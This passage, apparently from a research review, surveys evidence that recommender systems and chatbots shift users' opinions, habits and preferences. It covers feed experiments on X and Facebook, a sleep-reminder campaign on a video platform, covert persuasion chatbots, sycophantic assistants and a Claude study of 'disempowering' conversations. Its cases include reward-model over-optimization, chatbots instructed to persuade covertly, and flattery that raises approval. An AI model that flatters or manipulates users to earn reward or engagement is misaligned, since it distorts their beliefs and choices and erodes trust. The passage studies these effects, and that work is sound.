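One version was trained too hard to score well on the reward model. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on user conversations, yet a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now try to keep that rate below 65 per cent. This guards against replies that score well but don't please users, though not against replies that users like and that are bad for them.

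OpenAI also promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and Han and colleagues suggest training on retention and trust. Training on longer-term outcomes could penalize a lie about a booking, because the user eventually arrives at the airport without a ticket. But a longer horizon can also favour influencing users, as Carroll and colleagues' theorem about real-time reward showed. Han and colleagues note that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than heart reactions are. That may make it harder for training to produce such influence, but it would also make it harder for a developer to tell why users stayed.

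## Field experiments with real recommender systems

Whether a recommender can increase its reward by changing its users depends on what it is rewarded for and how far ahead it optimizes, and platforms publish little about either. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) give one of the fuller accounts in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a study of one of China's largest short-video platforms. For each video it might show, the platform's system predicts how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share it, then combines these predictions using weights that reflect the company's business goals. The company mainly cares about total engagement, because advertising, virtual gifts and product sales all bring in more money when people spend longer on the app. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, similarly say that social media ranking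 consists largely of predicting views, clicks and watch time.

A score like this rates one video at a time and doesn't account for what the user will want next month. But some published systems take later behaviour into account. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used reinforcement learning to train a YouTube recommender, and credited each recommendation with the user's activity over the next four to ten hours. *SlateQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that another long-horizon method, tested on YouTube, increased engagement compared with a system that maximized immediate engagement. Engineers at Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, as Gauci, Conti and colleagues reported in *Horizon* (2018). Xu, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta (2023) later used reinforcement learning to favour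 recommendations with higher long-term engagement in a system that allocates slots by auction.

These horizons are long enough to reward some kinds of influence. A system would be rewarded for showing a video that puts someone in the mood for another hour of watching, since that hour falls well within ten hours, but mostly not for a change in political opinion that builds up over two months. These papers report engagement, so they don't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

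Platforms also choose between versions of a recommender with A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users. A test that lasts for weeks can favor versions that change their users, even when every version is myopic, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

### Seven weeks on X

The most direct evidence that a working feed algorithm changes opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of these feeds and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

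Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure separately what happens when the algorithm is switched on for people who had been without it, and when it is switched off for people who were used to it. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

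| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
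| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. But the significant estimates are imprecise because they come from only 1,206 people, and from even fewer for the accounts they followed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift in priorities, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results. Switching the algorithm on moved this index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

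Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one). The estimates were very close to zero. The shifts in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm on may matter more than switching it off because people who switch it off keep the accounts it led them to follow, so their feed may change less than one would expect. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organizations 58 per cent less often. It promoted both conservative and liberal posts, but conservative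 ones more. People who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and continued to see their posts whichever feed they used. In the chronological feeds alone, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm.

This explanation fits the data, but the two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment. Perhaps people who actively choose a chronological feed react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education, race and how often people used X, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

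The experiment is good evidence that a real recommender influenced its users, but it does not show that X gained from the change in their opinions. People used X more with the algorithm on, but the algorithm also showed them more popular posts, with nearly five times as many likes on average. This could explain the extra use even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

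Academics and Meta had run larger experiments during the 2020 US election and found no such shifts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent far less time on the platforms, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization, political knowledge and participation did not change detectably.

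Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm on but made it show 23,377 Facebook users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, these sources supplied 36 per cent of what those users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. In a third experiment, summarized by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users and also found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

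Meta's involvement raised doubts about the studies' independence. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but adjusted the mix. One version offered two videos from each side of the debate, while the other offered three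 from the same side as the video just watched and one from the opposing side.

The slanted version changed what people watched. Conservatives, for instance, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with the balanced version. But the slanted version had almost no effect on opinions, even though the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The main exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 towards the conservative end and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction.

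The first video did influence moderates, so their opinions were not fixed. The difference between starting with a liberal and a conservative video was two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could reliably detect. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned some participants to increasingly extreme videos. The researchers had to construct these sequences because the real recommendations they collected became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. The experiments are strong evidence against large effects from one session, which lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues stress that the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of viewing or the effects on a small group of susceptible people.

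### How the political results fit together

Most of these findings are compatible. Guess and colleagues only tested switching an algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from that either. Both studies also found no effect on affective polarization. The shifts on X occurred among people new to the algorithm and concerned current events, where opinions may be less settled than party loyalties.

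The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, whereas political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The two studies classified posts differently, but the gap is large enough that a change of feed probably alters a person's political reading much more on X than on Facebook. The combined shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, which is also the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out for all their measures, so they might have missed a slightly smaller shift.

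The main difference between X and Liu and colleagues' site is how long people used them. If people change because they gradually follow new accounts, that can't happen in a single session with five videos. But if the people who had chosen X's chronological feed were unusually easy to influence, the null results are a better guide to the average user. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to one feed or the other could help settle this.

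Stray and colleagues showed that a feed can affect polarization when designed to do so. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. The alternatives included a ranking that promoted reasoned and compassionate posts and one that added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. An effect this small would have been easy to miss in the earlier experiments.

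The same experiment suggests that less polarizing feeds don't always reduce platform use. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures combine people's reactions to different posts with any effect of having become less polarized, so they don't measure how much engagement a platform would gain or lose from the change in its users alone.

All these experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals while most of their friends kept the usual ones. If a feed influences people partly by changing what their friends post and talk about, its effect on a whole society could be larger than the effects measured in these experiments.

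### Ratings and habits

Influence on political views may be hard to find, because many people's views are already firm. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on entertainment. Before watching a television programme, or reading a joke in the third experiment, participants saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers had altered or invented some of these predictions. People who saw higher predictions gave higher ratings, and larger alterations generally produced larger effects. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to doubt the system's reliability.

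When a displayed prediction pulls ratings towards it, this can help a recommender that is scored on accuracy. Suppose someone would have given a programme three stars, but sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.3. The prediction error drops from 1 to 0.7. The system also receives the 3.3 as evidence of the person's taste, which makes its mistake harder to detect. But the participants gave their ratings straight away. They may have enjoyed the programme more, or they may have enjoyed it no more than they otherwise would have and chosen a number near the one they had seen. Either could happen without changing what they wanted to watch a month later.

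Habits are better evidence of a lasting change. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song temporarily paid a random group of smartphone users to spend less time on social media. These users still spent less time on it after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people more likely to use it tomorrow. The researchers also let people set limits on their future use, and many cut back this way. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

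Habit formation could increase a long-horizon recommender's reward, because an extra hour of use now leads to more hours later, even if the person's taste in videos stays the same. But Allcott and colleagues varied payments and limits rather than recommendations, so they didn't measure how much a recommender contributes to the habit or whether one had learned to encourage it.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

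Luo and colleagues studied how people and a recommender both reacted to a temporary change. For about a week in spring 2022, the Chinese platform ran a campaign to discourage late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random tenth of users. It removed the bonus for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

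The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher, even though the platform had stopped promoting the reminders.

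Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender was correcting a mistake about tastes its users already had. In their account, it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When the campaign showed them more, they responded, and the system adjusted its later recommendations.

The main evidence is that the system recommended more videos about games, anime and sports after the campaign, and fewer about cars, books and farming. The categories that grew most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity content already saw more of. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. This suggests that people hadn't simply become more attached to the app.

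The explanation leaves some questions open. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for games. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the celebrity share would rise most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content. The estimates roughly follow that pattern, but they are too imprecise to rule out no difference.

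A late-night habit might explain part of the result. Use increased most at night, and the system uses the time of day when it scores videos. If people stayed up later and the platform tends to show more games at night, their feeds would contain more games even if the system had learned nothing new about them. Live viewing didn't increase, which counts against a general habit of staying up with the app, but not against a habit of watching short videos in bed. Luo and colleagues argue that habits should repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed, but this doesn't address the possibility that the feed changed because people were watching later at night.

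The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the campaign had lasting effects, and moderate evidence that the recommender adapted to behaviour the campaign had caused. It is not evidence of user tampering, because the platform chose the campaign and the researchers did not test whether the system had learned to change people to increase later engagement.

### What a change in clicks can mean

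Someone who clicks on more gaming videos over a month may have come to like games. Or the platform may have offered them more gaming videos, or better ones. They may also have started to trust the feed, and so give an unfamiliar video a few more seconds before swiping it away. In that last case, they have changed their beliefs about the feed but not their taste in videos.

Luo and colleagues separate part of this by dividing the number of videos played into two factors:

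$$\text{Played} = \text{Recommended} \times \text{Conversion rate}$$

What a user watches depends on what the system offers and on the conversion rate, which is the proportion of offered videos that the user watches. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.89 per cent and their share of viewing by 4.32 per cent. About nine-tenths of the increase in viewing share therefore came from a change in what the platform offered. An analyst who looked only at viewing would probably have mistaken most of the increase for greater interest in games.

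The conversion rate is still hard to interpret because it rose in almost every category, including those that had little to do with celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better choices of videos within each category, but they can't fully exclude the possibility that users became more willing to watch whatever came up. A taste for short videos in general would produce the same data.

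The same difficulty arises in interpreting which accounts people follow. Users can only follow activists they have come across, so they may follow more conservative accounts because they saw more of them, not because their preferences changed. Gauthier and colleagues' surveys are more informative because everyone answered the same questions, whatever their feed contained. But opinions about a criminal investigation depend on both values and beliefs about the facts, and the survey questions do not separate the two.

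To measure changes in taste, researchers could give everyone the same test after an experiment. People from both groups would choose from an identical set of videos outside the app, with no predicted ratings and no indication that a recommender had selected them. This would hold constant the available items and people's trust in the feed. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether any difference lasts. Researchers would still need to ask what people believed about the videos, since someone may choose a news clip because of a false belief about its subject.

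### How to test whether influence pays

Even a perfect measure of taste would show only that a recommender changes users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploited tampering requires switching off that effect, which nobody can do with real users. But researchers could vary how much a particular change in taste helps the system meet its goal.

Suppose a platform trains two copies of a long-horizon recommender on separate random groups of users. During each user's first four weeks on the platform, every click earns one point in both groups. After that, clicks on cooking videos earn two points in the first group, and clicks on gardening videos earn two points in the second. A myopic system should treat the two groups alike during the first four weeks. If the long-horizon system showed the first group more cooking videos than the second then, the later change in rewards would be the likely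 cause.

The system might just be identifying people who already like cooking, though. The researchers would also have to give both groups the same taste test before the payoffs changed. If the first group liked cooking more, that would show that the preparation had changed people. To find out whether this change caused the gain, the researchers could check whether the system concentrated on people whose tastes were easy to move, even when that meant fewer immediate clicks, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. They would need several training runs for each payoff, because two runs can differ by chance. The copies would also have to learn from separate data, or each could be influenced by the other's users.

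No published field study appears to have used a design like this. Gauthier and colleagues and the researchers who worked with Meta randomized which feed people saw, but not what the algorithm was rewarded for. Liu and colleagues chose the mix of recommendations themselves, and Stray and colleagues tested rankings that people had designed to be beneficial. Luo and colleagues observed a system that learned from its users' reactions, but its objective was the same for everyone.

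The YouTube test in *SlateQ* came closer in one respect, because it compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one on live traffic. Ie and colleagues measured the gain in engagement. Surveying both groups' tastes before and after the test would have shown whether the long-horizon system changed its users' tastes more.

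## Experiments on how assistants change what people want and value

A recommender chooses among things other people have made, while an assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own replies and can fit them to each reader, which gives it more ways to influence people. Experiments have found effects on moral judgments, political opinions and whom people would rather confide in. These effects have different implications depending on where the influence came from. In some studies, researchers instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. In others, they gave a writing assistant a slant and let people use it for a set task. In a third group, people used a chatbot for advice or company, and nobody had told it to promote a particular opinion. Only this third group resembles cases where influence arises from serving users. The studies of deliberate persuasion still matter, because changing people can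 help a system meet its goal only if people can be changed.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Chatbots used for persuasion can be very effective in a single sitting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

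In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

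Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, as it had with 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the control scenarios hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

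The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift there anyway, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The control scenarios are a weak check on this drift, because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. Describing what changed as "moral values" is also generous, because someone who comes to think that the manager may have had a good reason has changed their view of one case, perhaps without changing their view of favouritism. Ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoers showed no overall effect after two weeks.

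These participants sat down to discuss the topic on which the chatbot was meant to change their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when the subject has to come up on its own. They built a chatbot and paid US voters to use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

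| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity only partly explains the small overall effect. Among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no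 more persuaded. A passing remark seems to influence people much less than a conversation about the subject. However, the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so some of the 21-point change may have faded later.

Covert persuasion also lowered users' approval of the chatbot. They rated it as more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group. Velez and colleagues then gave the opening messages of 437 conversations to a chatbot with the openly persuasive instructions, and scored its replies and the covert ones with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. In this setting, approval training would therefore discourage open persuasion, which changed the most minds. A user's opinion of basic income has little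 effect on how they rate a chatbot, so changing it does not help a system that depends on their approval.

### Writing assistants with a slant

An assistant can also influence people while helping them with something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the slant affected the opinions expressed in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that it had also shifted the writers' own attitudes.

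The effect on the post is less surprising, since people accept suggestions to save effort. The effect on attitudes might come from the arguments in the suggestions, or from people coming to believe what they had just written. Warning people may not help much. Teng and colleagues cite a later study in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even among people who already knew about the bias.

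Velez and colleagues estimated how long this kind of influence lasts. Before their main experiment, they paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or leaned towards the benefits. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. This is about half the immediate effect of the open conversation on basic income and five times the effect of the covert remarks, which again suggests that influence depends heavily on whether people are attending to the subject.

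In all these experiments, the researchers chose the direction of the influence. A company could build in a slant deliberately, or a model could pick one up from its training data. Either could happen without the system being rewarded for changing people's opinions.

### Confiding in a chatbot

The experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) come closer to the kind of influence that would help an AI system meet its goal. In two of them, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive, but not to win anyone over.

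After the five-minute conversations, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI over a human stranger for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations, which moved people away from AI more than the AI conversations moved people towards it. Based on the numbers in each group, about 68 per cent of the people assigned to the AI had preferred an AI beforehand, as had about 62 per cent of those assigned to a person. The share preferring an AI therefore rose by about 2 points after a conversation with the AI and fell by about 17 after a conversation with a stranger. These changes are approximate because the questions asked before and after were worded slightly differently.

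Stronger evidence comes from a month-long trial that the researchers ran with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a person. The final analysis covered 981 people:

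| Daily conversations | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Compared with non-personal conversations, both personal and open-ended conversations significantly raised participants' preference for a chatbot, but only personal conversations significantly lowered their preference for a person. The open-ended group is most relevant to everyday life, because its members used ChatGPT much as they might have anyway.

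Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a system that meets its goal by changing people, because it shifts the preference people use to judge the product. Someone who has come to prefer confiding in a chatbot is probably more likely to return to the app, while someone who has changed their mind about basic income is not. If the company measures success by how often people return, its figures improve, even though nobody told the model to compete with its users' friends. The figures would also be accurate, as with the viewer who has come to love political videos.

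An objective can reward a shift in users' preferences only if it covers enough time for the shift to affect the result. A target for monthly use can reflect a preference that develops over the month after a conversation, but a rating given at the end of that conversation can't.

Some of the change may reflect what people learned about chatbots rather than a new taste. In the laboratory experiments, talking to the AI raised people's ratings of the emotional support it could offer by about one point on a seven-point scale. A person who expected a chatbot to be cold and finds it sympathetic has corrected a belief but may still want the same things from a listener. This explains the growing preference for chatbots better than the declining preference for people, since the conversations taught participants nothing about their friends. But that decline may have occurred because participants felt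 less need for a second listener.

The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can compare kinds of conversation but can't measure the effect of using a chatbot versus not using one. Shi and colleagues recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to. The final analysis left out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they had used the chatbot too little or missed surveys, which may have made the groups less alike. At the start, the personal group's preference for chatbots was 11 points higher than the non-personal group's, a gap that random assignment alone would seldom produce in groups of this size. The researchers adjusted for these starting preferences but couldn't adjust for every other difference that these exclusions might have caused.

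Each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated a user's feelings was associated with roughly double the odds that the user chose a chatbot at the end. Validation may not have caused this preference, because people who are warming to a chatbot probably tell it more about their feelings and so receive more validation.

In a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, and personal information made no difference to either trend. They also came to find it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information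 with them.

Users became less comfortable asking other people for advice if their chatbot had no personal information or had a memory, but not if it had a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. This experiment also lacked a group without AI, so the general trends could partly be due to participants spending a week thinking about relationships.

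### Assistants that agree too readily

If validation attracts people to a chatbot, a more sycophantic chatbot should attract them more. Earlier research was mostly on single conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) summarizes experiments in which sycophantic assistants made people more certain of their position, less willing to repair a damaged relationship and more extreme in their political attitudes.

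Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to affirm whatever the user thought, one to stay neutral and one to challenge the user. The sycophantic version was not told to promote itself or any opinion of its own. In the main study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these versions over three weeks or had none. The conversations were about situations where people could make bad decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

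People still tended to prefer friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of seven), though they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that finding needs replication more than the one about advice.

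In a separate study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

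Such choices closely resemble the comparisons that developers collect from raters. Training on them would reward sycophancy, and the three-week study suggests that sycophancy makes people more inclined to bring their problems to the chatbot. But the reward comes immediately, because people enjoy being agreed with. A system that pursued only immediate reward would learn to flatter just as much if flattery had no effect on anyone's later preferences, so the change in preferences would be a side effect.

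Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reported more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either consulted an ordinary chatbot, consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided alone.

The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent had predicted the reverse. The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its slant. A more sycophantic chatbot brought people less close together, but did not leave them further apart than if they had decided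 alone.

The two sets of experiments seem to disagree most about what people like. People found conversations with Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with a neutral version that had been stripped of validating language in a second step, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an ordinary chatbot, which already agreed with users about as much as the average of 102 other models they tested. Perhaps people like the amount of agreement they currently get and don't want more. If so, training a chatbot on their approval would make it more agreeable only up to about that level.

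The topic of conversation may also matter. Someone deciding how to invest wants a good return and can see that a chatbot that merely agrees is of little help, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want sympathy for its own sake. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that the study of single conversations about politics found no effect from standard models, and that the study of damaged relationships compared a sycophantic assistant with a deliberately anti-sycophantic one. Results from assistants with exaggerated behavior are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary assistants distort people's judgment.

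### Conversations outside experiments

People in a trial talk to a chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers will read the results. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that these participants may behave differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Records of real conversations avoid this problem but lack random assignment.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, pronounced a partner "toxic", or wrote all of a user's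 messages to a romantic interest.

The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In most cases involving value judgments, the user had asked for the judgment.

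In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief. It was below average when a user had acted against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of these conversations by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users therefore seem to give lower ratings to influence that they notice and dislike, but not to influence that they fail to notice.

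The ratings don't show what people would have thought of a different reply. A conversation can also have "disempowerment potential" without changing the user. Someone who believes in a conspiracy at the end of a conversation may have believed in it just as firmly at the start, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Claude's classifications usually fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the model had changed, its users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

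There is even less evidence over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used the chatbot service Character.AI. Using a chatbot for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second, and people whose social lives are already shrinking may be the ones who turn to a chatbot for companionship. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in time spent with others, but their study lasted three weeks and most of their participants were not seeking a companion.

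### Whether any assistant sought the change

None of these studies shows a system trying to change people in order to earn reward. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. In the studies of ordinary use, the chatbot's warmth or agreeableness was enough to produce the effect. None of the trials trained a model on how its users' preferences had developed, so no model could have learned during them that a growing preference for chatbots would bring it more reward.

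These studies also can't show whether a model learned to influence people during earlier training. GPT-4o might validate people's feelings because raters like validation in the moment, or because an earlier round of training favoured versions that people came back to. The month of conversations would look the same in either case. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could adapt the test that compares two copies of a recommender. They would train one copy of a chatbot on ratings of single conversations, and the other on ratings plus how much people used it over the following month.

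Sharma and colleagues tested one reward model directly, which gives evidence about a training objective rather than a trained model's behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the best answers using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model showed less of a preference about them than users' thumbs-up ratings had suggested. But it scored one reply at a time, so the test doesn't show which replies would score well under a reward that counted next month's conversations.

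## Penalties on preference shifts

To discourage a system from gaining reward by changing its users' preferences, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward during training. The penalty grows as the system gains more from shifting those preferences away from some acceptable course. The developer must therefore forecast how people would change under an unreleased system and decide what to compare that forecast with. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do both for recommender systems and tested it on simulated users.

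### Forecasting a shift

Their method represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector (a list of numbers), u_t, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product u_t · x, which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. At each step, the recommender shows a slate of items, s, and the user picks one.

A platform's logs record slates and choices but not preferences. To work back from choices to preferences, the researchers assume that they know how people choose:

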